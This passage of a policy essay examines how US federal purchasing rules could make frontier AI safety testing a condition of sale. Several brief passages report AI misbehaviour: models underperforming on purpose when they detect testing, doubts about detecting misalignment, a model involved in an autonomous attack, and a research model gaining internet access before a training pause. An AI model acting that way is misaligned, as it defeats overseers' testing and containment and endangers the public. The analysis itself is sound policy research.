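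GSA can therefore drop the clause as easily as the budget office dropped its software attestation form in January. Vendors already had some time to prepare, since GSA planned to add the clause to its supply schedule on November 6. BuildSmart's article on the March draft described a 60-day window for accepting such changes. If vendors get the same window this time, it closes in early January 2027.

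The memo would also make it hard for GSA to add a safety requirement on its own initiative. It tells staff to minimize regulations that don't rest on a statute or an executive order, aren't essential to sound purchasing and don't match the government-wide rewrite of the purchasing rules. The neutrality terms rest on an executive order, and a test for dangerous capabilities would need one too, or a good argument that it was essential. The memo also bars GSA's regulations from requiring vendor certifications unless federal law on certifications allows them, which would complicate a rule based on self-certification.

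No government-wide AI clause exists yet, though BuildSmart thought the FAR Council, which writes federal purchasing regulations, would probably produce one. In October, Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported a call for the council to set standards for agencies' own use of AI to judge bids, which no federal purchasing rule covers.

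### The Energy Department's condition of payment

The Energy Department went further than GSA on political neutrality. Tillipman describes a 2026 letter instructing the department's contracting officers to put a clause called "Ensuring Unbiased AI Principles" into the relevant contracts. Subcontractors at every level have to accept the clause, and a vendor that doesn't comply may lose the contract.

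The letter also calls compliance "material" to whether a vendor can win a contract and get paid. By using that word, the Energy Department has tried to rule out a defense under the False Claims Act, in which a company accused of fraud argues that its false statement didn't matter to the government's decision to pay.

A False Claims Act suit against an AI vendor may not succeed, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the government can't make a requirement material just by labeling it a condition of payment. The government would also have trouble proving that a vendor knew its model was biased, since there is no agreed test for bias. But a company deciding whether to sign a contract still has to account for the possibility of paying triple damages, and a vague requirement makes that risk harder to estimate.

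As a result, the harshest written penalty in these civilian clauses applies to a model's political slant. The Energy Department could attach the same penalty to a safety test without creating a new legal mechanism.

### Testing that companies agree to

The government tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, runs the tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI or its predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, test their models before and after release since 2024. In May 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to testing and that the older agreements had changed to fit the administration's AI plan. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

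CAISI already has a link to purchasing. In March 2026 it agreed to support GSA's evaluations for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out AI models. If GSA decided to use its contractual right to test for "safety," it could ask CAISI for help.

In early June Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security," which added a new channel. Tillipman's account suggests it works like this:

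1. A developer with a new model can ask the government whether it counts as a "covered frontier model."
2. Officials compare the model with a classified benchmark, which appears to concentrate on its ability to carry out cyberattacks.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. NIST helps to develop the benchmark but doesn't make the decision.
4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. It also helps choose those partners, which are meant to use the early access to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

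The order says that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release. An earlier draft set the access period at 90 days. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The president signed the shorter version 12 days later.

OpenAI promised within days to take part, and Anthropic praised the order. Tillipman gives several reasons for companies to welcome a rule that can't compel them. They would help write the details, and cooperating is the best argument against a mandatory system. They also sell to the government and had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

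CAISI's public role has shrunk in the meantime, though its testing continued in private. A week after the signing, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect.

### The September accord

The latest commitments are also voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" here means AI in general, because an order signed the same day told agencies to use the term that way, as Arnold & Porter explained in November.

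Reuters reported on December 3 that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before that deadline, although the auditors can use the month to learn how each company works. A company that misses the December 31 deadline would break a promise to the president, which may have other consequences but isn't a breach of contract.

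In December 2026 the position is as follows.

| Measure | What it asks of AI companies | Binding? | Latest step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSA clause | Protect government data, report violations and weakened guardrails, allow government tests | Yes, in contracts that include it | In force since October 19; no date for formal rulemaking |
| Energy Department clause | Follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Yes, including subcontractors | Contracting officers must insert it in relevant contracts |
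| CAISI agreements | Let the government test models before and after release | No | Five companies had joined by May |
| June order | Give up to 30 days' early access to covered models | No | Framework and benchmark due August 1 |
| September accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | No | Due December 31; minimum standards due January 31 |

The binding measures say little about severe harm, and the measures that deal with severe harm aren't binding.

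### Three ways to make testing a condition of sale

Tillipman expects the voluntary testing to become a requirement anyway, through purchasing, and describes three ways it could happen.

Congress could write the requirement into a statute, as it did for accessible technology in Section 508. This would be the most open way and the hardest for a later president to undo, but she doubts Congress will act.

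The executive branch can set requirements for AI vendors through an order, then a budget office memo, then contract clauses. The neutrality principles reached GSA and the Energy Department this way. NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum issued days after the June order, tells defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that show a pattern of acting against its AI policies.

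An agency could also prefer vendors whose models have gone through the testing, without any new rule. Suppose it scores bids out of 100 and awards up to 10 points for evidence that the vendor controls risk. A bidder with an untested model earns 84 points on everything else and none of the 10. Its rival earns only 78 on everything else but gets the full 10 because the government has tested its model, so it wins by 88 to 84. The loser will choose a tested model next time. Once most bidders have one, the agency can make testing a minimum condition and exclude hardly anybody.

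Tillipman thinks this kind of preference is often more powerful at first than a formal rule, because it changes how vendors behave before anyone announces a mandate. It also spreads to companies that never sell to the government directly, because a contractor that could face a fraud case over its AI supplier's failings will write the same terms into its contract with that supplier.

Tillipman's argument about incentives is convincing, since an official choosing between two models won't want to explain later why the agency picked the untested one. Her claim that federal risk frameworks outlast the administrations that create them is weaker. She cites FedRAMP, which went from a memo to a statute, and the Pentagon's security certification, but three weeks after her article appeared, the Pentagon suspended the outside assessments at the center of that certification. The software attestation form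 lasted nineteen months. Even the neutrality principles, which had a president's order behind them, lost most of their contract wording after vendors commented. Purchasing rules can become lasting requirements, as she describes, but vendors have often weakened them first.

When agencies adopt purchasing preferences without publishing a draft, vendors have a harder time fighting them because there is nothing to comment on. These preferences are also harder to study, and nobody seems to have counted how many solicitations already favor vendors that participate in government testing.

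### A threshold that outsiders can't see

Tillipman's main objection to the June order is that everything would depend on a secret benchmark. The government doesn't publish the threshold for a covered model. It shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate," and nobody gets a right to enforce the order in court. A losing bidder could challenge what the solicitation said or how the agency scored the bids, but probably not the benchmark behind them.

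She accepts that the test questions have to stay secret, because developers would train their models to pass a published test. But she objects that the government has also hidden the standard, the reasons for a decision and any way to contest it. GSA's June draft came closer to a fair compromise. It kept the government's tests private but required officials to show a vendor, in confidence, enough to understand a finding against it and fix the problem.

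The label could also confuse buyers. A covered model is one the government considers powerful enough to need special handling, so the label is a warning. But a vendor could advertise that its model had been through the process, and a busy purchasing official could mistake that for approval.

Tillipman would put CAISI in charge of the public side of the system. CAISI would publish a common testing method, and accredited private assessors would carry out the tests in secure conditions. The NSA would supply classified threat details in a confidential annex but would not decide which models count. She divides the work this way to address the worry that a single institution with early access to every frontier model would be a target for spies and easy for the industry to influence.

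The design copies the best feature of FedRAMP, which lets many agencies rely on one assessment. It also has drawbacks that she mentions only briefly. CAISI lacks the money and legal authority for the job. Only Congress can provide them, and she expects it to do nothing. Sending unreleased models to several private assessors, even under strict security, gives thieves more places to steal them from. And the NSA knows more about cyberattacks than CAISI does, which is presumably why the White House chose it.

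### The proposal for mandatory safety reviews

In May 2026, shortly before the June order, the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making safety reviews a condition of government contracts. Such a rule would let the government require reviews without waiting for a voluntary program to become mandatory.

Both this proposal and Tillipman's would face the objections that nearly stopped the June order. The most prominent was that early access would slow American developers in their race with China. A review would take time, but how much it slowed a company would depend on whether the company had to wait for the result before releasing the model publicly or only before selling it to agencies. A purchasing condition would normally delay only the agency sales, so a company could launch commercially on schedule and sell to agencies later.

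Critics also feared that voluntary review would turn into a licensing system without a vote in Congress. A written contract condition addresses this concern better than an unstated preference. Officials would have to publish it, vendors could comment on it as they did on the GSA clause, and a losing bidder could see which rule it had failed. A company could still sell its model to private customers without passing, which a licensing system would not allow. This difference shrinks if the condition flows down to every supplier, because a company could then lose a large share of its business customers as well as the government.

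The government would also be judging products that it wants to use. An agency would have a reason to pass a model it needed quickly and to fail one from a vendor that had annoyed it. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic over two limits on its model, one of which the company defended on grounds of reliability. If the same officials ran the safety reviews, vendors would have good reason to doubt that the reviews were about safety. Accredited outside assessors working to a published standard, as in Tillipman's design, would reduce that problem if the buyer couldn't overrule them in private.

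## Whether the conditions hold for frontier AI

No published federal rule bars agencies from buying a frontier AI model that fails a test for severe harm. The seven conditions from the earlier mandates suggest how such a rule would fare. One of them, the government's size as a buyer, is harder to meet for frontier AI than it was for computers in 1993, when agencies bought up to a tenth of all machines.

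### What governments spend on frontier models

Anthropic told investors before its 2026 share offering that government agency contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, told its investors that strong relationships with US agencies were critical to its business.

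Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, which puts government contracts below $500 million. Anthropic's head of public sector gave a similar figure in a March court filing, expecting sales to public bodies to reach an annual rate of more than half a billion dollars in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

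OpenAI and Google don't seem to publish a comparable share. Google's cloud business sold $20 billion of services in the first quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Google Cloud’s $80B Run Rate, 800 Percent AI Growth And $462B Backlog*, but that total covers all customers. OpenAI gives a number of users instead. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that more than 1 million government employees have access to ChatGPT. The license normally costs $15 per user a month, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*, so a million licenses at full price would bring in $180 million a year, about what Anthropic took in each day in the third quarter.

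Agencies haven't been paying full price. In 2025 OpenAI charged each agency $1 for a year of ChatGPT, and Anthropic offered similar terms. Google and xAI charged less than 50 cents, and Microsoft gave away its Copilot assistant for a year, according to a Korean news report (정, 2026, *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*). Since October 1, 2026, OpenAI has charged agencies half the usual price for what they use, with no license fee or minimum spend, under a deal that runs to the end of 2028. GSA attributes $1.4 billion of the savings from its OneGov purchasing deals to AI tools. Agencies might have bought less at list price, so vendors probably gave up less revenue than that.

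A vendor that charges a dollar per agency loses money on government sales, because serving the users costs more than that. Under the first cost test, such a vendor should refuse any requirement. Vendors accepted the loss, so they must have expected something else in return, most likely future sales. Anthropic's head of public sector expected public sector business to bring in several billion dollars within five years.

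If Anthropic's government sales reached $500 million a year and half of that were profit, a generous assumption given the discounts, a requirement could cost up to $250 million a year before the company had a financial reason to stop selling to the government. If outside testing cost $5 million a model and Anthropic released six models a year, it would pay $30 million and keep selling.

A compulsory wait, by contrast, could cost Anthropic more than it earns from government. The company took in about $5.5 billion every 30 days in the third quarter. If a 30-day delay to a new model sent customers to a rival's newer one and cost Anthropic more than 4.5 percent of that month's sales, the loss would exceed its whole year's profit from government. With six such delays a year, an average loss of about 0.75 percent of a month's sales per delay would be enough to equal that profit. A wait that applied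 only to agencies would cost far less, because the company could sell the model to everyone else in the meantime.

The government is therefore a small customer of Anthropic and probably of OpenAI. It can get them to accept a test, but not to slow down. SpaceX could be an exception if a rule covered the whole company, because it would then risk losing its rocket contracts as well as its AI sales.

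### Customers who follow the government

Exclusion can cost a vendor more than the lost agency sales if other customers leave too. After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the "situation" with the Pentagon, according to Anthropic's chief commercial officer in court filings summarized by The Standard. The officer also said that another customer paused a $15 million contract and that the dispute disrupted talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million in total. Anthropic wanted a judge to block the designation, so it had a strong incentive to describe the damage fully, but these are specific contracts and the sums are plausible.

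Defense contractors had more reason to leave, because Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had told them to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The cloud companies that resell models could matter even more, because they also sell a lot to agencies. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research firm. That is an average of about 5 percent each, so losing a typical one would cost Anthropic at least five times as much as losing every government contract.

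Anthropic's revenue doesn't show such losses. It rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, right after the blacklisting, and to $17.0 billion in the third. Growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes to complaints about the models and strong competition from OpenAI. But a judge had blocked the widest measures within four weeks, so these figures aren't evidence of what a lasting ban would have done. In October the company was still warning investors of possible "material revenue losses" from the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

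The larger weakness in this reply is that Anthropic's customers were reacting to an accusation that the company was a security threat. A vendor that merely misses a purchasing requirement faces no such accusation. Businesses routinely buy cloud services that FedRAMP has never approved, without thinking less of the vendor. The government could frighten private customers by giving vendors that fail the requirement a harsher label, but vendors could then challenge the label in court, as Anthropic did.

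### Writing a safety requirement as a test

An inspector could check an Energy Star monitor by measuring its power use. Some AI safety requirements are nearly as easy to check. An agency can see whether a vendor has published a safety plan, hired an outside auditor or let government testers try a model before release.

Testing for dangerous capabilities takes more work. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice network and count how many of the steps it completes. A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may mean only that the testers gave poor instructions or too little time. A vendor that wants a low score has no reason to help the testers improve, and a model may underperform on purpose if it detects that it is being tested. A result showing that a model has a dangerous capability is therefore more reliable than one suggesting that it does not.

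Misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is even harder to test for. In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

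If an agency had required Anthropic to certify that this risk was low, Anthropic could have signed, and the statement would probably have been accurate, but for a reason that stops applying as the models improve. The False Claims Act would add little. Investigators could compare the defense firm MORSE's cybersecurity claims with a consultant's score, but no agreed score exists for misalignment. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a company knew its judgment was wrong when the outside reviewer shared it.

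METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A buyer with only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, much as agencies were about accessibility when they trusted vendors' reports.

Even a reviewer with inside access may not be able to show others its evidence. In its November *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Anthropic redacted most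 of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. The reason is fair, but agencies would have to trust METR's conclusion, and a competitor that lost a contract couldn't check it. FedRAMP partly avoids this problem by letting agencies read a vendor's full security package in confidence.

A safety requirement is easy to check if it concerns a procedure, difficult but possible to check if it concerns a capability, and close to impossible to check if it concerns alignment. Vendors' ability to supply a working product by the deadline varies in much the same way. They can already submit a model for testing or put filters on it, but none can supply a model that it has shown to be aligned. Requiring one would repeat the mistake of the OSI mandates, and vendors would respond with paperwork.

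### Who would check, and what failing would cost

One advantage of frontier AI over defense contracting is that there is much less to inspect. The Pentagon needed assessors for about 78,000 contractors. Six companies signed up to the White House's September deadlines for outside auditors, and if each released six important models a year, testers would have 36 a year to examine. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, after less than two years of agreements with developers. It would need more staff to keep up, but not the thousands of new assessors that the Pentagon's scheme lacked.

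Qualified people could still be hard to find. Someone who can judge a frontier model's behavior can also earn a great deal at the company that built it, which wasn't true of most machine shop auditors.

Penalties are the weaker half of this condition. In August 2026, agencies gained access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, weeks after one of the advanced models was involved in an autonomous digital attack (Kelley 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*). Agencies got the models through a FedRAMP-authorized version of ChatGPT Enterprise, and FedRAMP's reviews don't test how a model behaves.

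Officials would also find it hard to turn down the best models. Parts of the government reportedly kept using Anthropic's models during the dispute. Still, an agency can switch to a rival's model more easily than it can replace a missile maker, so a threat to drop one vendor is credible. If several vendors failed the same test at once, the government would probably change the test.

### Requirements inside the model and around it

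A frontier developer trains one very expensive model and sells it in many forms. A government requirement that changes the model itself tends to affect every customer, but the developer can change the surrounding service for the government alone.

| Requirement | Where the work happens | Cost of a separate government version | Who is affected besides agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | Shared model | None needed, since one test covers every copy | All users of that model |
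| Leave hazardous material out of the training data | Shared model | Training a second model | Everyone, or nobody if the vendor quits the government market |
| Train the model to refuse certain requests | Shared model, with later adjustments | Moderate | Depends on the adjustments |
| Filter requests and answers | Around the model | Low | Probably nobody |
| Log what users do | Around the model | Low | Probably nobody |
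| Host the model on approved servers | Around the model | Already paid | Nobody |

Vendors already sell government versions of the last kind. Google set up Google Public Sector in 2022 as an independent entity that uses the company's cloud technology and runs isolated copies for some customers, according to Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector*. It rolled out Gemini for Government before Gemini for Enterprise, so a government version needn't lag behind the commercial one as it did under FedRAMP. Anthropic had Claude Gov for defense and intelligence agencies, with looser limits than its commercial product, and a vendor could tighten limits for a single customer in the same way.

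The result of the second cost test therefore depends on the requirement. Vendors could cheaply build a separate version for agencies to meet requirements on filters and logs, because most of it already exists, so private customers would see little change. A requirement on training data would mean training another frontier model for the separate version, which no vendor would do for 1 percent of its revenue. The vendor would either change the model for everyone or stop selling to agencies.

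Testing is the most promising case because it adds nothing to the cost of private sales. Once CAISI has examined a model, the results hold for every customer who uses it. But testing only identifies dangers. The usual remedy is a filter, which a vendor could give to agencies and leave off elsewhere. To protect the public, a mandate would have to require the remedy in the commercial product too, which would add to the cost of every private sale.

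Private customers may resist some of those changes. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the problems with Anthropic's Fable model in the third quarter, and a rule requiring vendors to keep everyone's logs for safety monitoring could deter customers for similar reasons. Companies are also watching the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40 percent reported AI cost savings below 10 percent.

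A rule aimed at some users has already changed a frontier product for all of them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic disabled both for every customer to be sure of complying, and restored them after the department lifted the restrictions, Business Standard reported. The company presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign nationals, so it applied the restriction to everyone, which fits the cost test. Unlike a purchasing mandate, however, an export restriction is law, so the company couldn't avoid it by giving up a market.

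### A new model every two months

GPT-5.6 reached agencies on August 4, 2026. By September 10 OpenAI was offering them its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and by November 17 the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking GPT-6.2 Astra. That is a new flagship roughly every seven or eight weeks.

Past evaluations took much longer. Windows NT 3.5 received its security rating after ten months, and FedRAMP could take up to a year to review a significant change to a cloud service.

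At OpenAI's recent pace, the company would release about six new models during a ten-month evaluation. Agencies would have to choose between an approved but badly outdated model and a current, unapproved one. The president's June order provides for up to 30 days of early access, which fits the release schedule better, although METR's review of Anthropic's July risk claim didn't appear until October.

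Slow reviews would be less of a problem if approval covered something that changes less often than the model. Vendors put up with slow reviews of encryption modules because they can update everything around the module in the meantime. In AI, the stable part might be the vendor's testing procedure. An assessor could check it once a year, and the vendor would run it on each new model and report the results. This is quicker, but it puts the vendor back in charge of testing its own product, so someone else would need to repeat a sample of the tests.

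The fast release schedule makes the last condition, that a rule should outlast the product cycle, easier to meet. The software attestation form lasted only nineteen months, but an AI rule that lasted as long would cover about eleven releases. The rule's contents might become outdated within that time, because a pass mark that separates safe from dangerous models in January may no longer do so by autumn.

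Vendors still need to trust that a rule will last before they spend money on anything that would serve more than one model, such as secure testing rooms or a permanent safety team. Recent experience gives them little reason for that trust. GSA went through three drafts of its AI clause in seven months, and the Pentagon suspended its outside security assessments after companies had paid for them. A vendor might sensibly agree to tests it can stop at any time and put off the longer-term investments.

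### States, Europe and downloadable Chinese models

Other buyers could add the buying power that the federal government lacks. The September agreement between GSA and OpenAI is open to state, local and tribal governments, and OpenAI says this extends access to about 23 million people. Licenses for that many people would be worth more than $4 billion a year at the normal fee, though OpenAI has waived it.

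On December 4, OpenAI announced a deal that offers the same discount to California's state and local agencies (*Expanding AI access for California's public servants*). The agencies will use ChatGPT Enterprise, which private companies also buy, so their requirements could affect the wider market. If California made a safety test a condition of its next agreement, OpenAI would have less reason to keep a separate government version than it had under FedRAMP. But the 50 states might each write a different test, which would raise costs most for small developers.

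European law has more influence on AI developers than any of these buyers. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whoever the customer is. From August 2026, it lets the European Commission fine violators up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, three times the most that governments are likely to spend with Anthropic this year. A US agency that accepted the tests vendors already run for Europe would add almost nothing to their costs, but it would also change little, except for vendors that avoid the European market.

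Banks and other regulated companies are the private buyers most likely to ask for what the government requires. Some of them cut back on Claude after the government called Anthropic a risk, so they pay attention to the government's opinion. If the government published a summary of each model's test results, a bank could ask for it before signing a contract, as universities now ask for vendors' accessibility reports. Nobody seems to have tested whether banks would do this.

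Companies that download a model and run it themselves are much harder to reach. American startups and large companies are adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize, according to a report that the Republican chairs of two House committees released on November 20, 2026 (described in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). Examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The Chinese developer may have no US government sales to lose, and it need not have a contract with the American company that downloaded its model.

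The chairs recommended barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That would restrict an American company only in its government work, so Airbnb could keep using them to answer travelers' questions. Filters don't help much either, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the filters.

A costly safety mandate could make the problem worse. If American vendors passed the cost on to private customers, some would switch to Chinese models that hadn't passed any test, much as Marron predicted for green products. A test that the vendor pays for once shouldn't have this effect, but a requirement that made the commercial model refuse more requests might.

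### Training runs that no agency buys

A purchasing mandate applies to what a vendor sells, but some of the most serious AI risks arise before there is anything to sell. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models on September 20, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on October 1. No agency had bought that model, so a clause about the products agencies use wouldn't have covered it. GSA's clause, for example, requires a vendor to report weakened safeguards only in what it supplies.

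OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes new precautions that the company adopted without any contract requiring them. It trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company must review a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

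Internal use will matter more as AI does more of the research. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, Rijo reported. Eight days later it said it had met that definition, based on what it expected from future models. Mowshowitz reads the original filing as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

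The government could set a condition on the whole company, buying only from developers that follow certain rules in their own laboratories. Past purchasing mandates have governed how contractors run their businesses, including whom they hire and what they pay. Such a condition would face several obstacles.

A company-wide condition would have to bind the company that trained the model, even when another company sells it. Google sells to agencies through a separate entity, and many agencies buy models through resellers. GSA's final clause exempts a developer that never handles government data, but a company-wide condition would have to cover that developer too. Vendors objected strongly to a similar requirement in GSA's June draft.

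A rule covering a company's internal models would also need a legal link to what the government is buying. Courts struck down the vaccine requirement for contractors' employees, and a rule about research that no agency has ordered looks even further removed from a purchase. But the government could reasonably reply that if internal models help to write and train the next product, a fault in one could end up in the version that agencies use. The federal appeals court in Washington accepted a related point in September, when it gave weight to Anthropic's power to shape each new version of Claude through training. That case involved a military supply chain statute, so the argument is strongest for the Pentagon and weaker for an agency buying a tool to summarize letters.

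Assessors would then need access to the developer's internal work. The Pentagon's certification scheme shows that assessors can check a company's own systems, though contractors limited the cost by separating the systems that held protected files from the rest. An AI developer might similarly show assessors a well-run product team while its research continued elsewhere. Outside evaluators who work within the company would be harder to mislead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators even if other companies do not, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

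How much a company sells to the government determines which of these conditions it would accept. Anthropic would probably agree to embedded evaluators or incident reports, because it plans to do some of this anyway and the cost is small. It wouldn't pause a training run to protect government sales that make up less than 1 percent of its revenue, because it believes falling behind could cost it the rest. OpenAI's government sales are probably also too small to persuade it to pause.

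A law applies to developers whether or not they want government customers. In September 2025, California enacted one that requires large frontier developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law covers internal use, which purchasing rules miss, but developers make the assessments themselves, so it has the same weakness that METR found in Anthropic's risk report.
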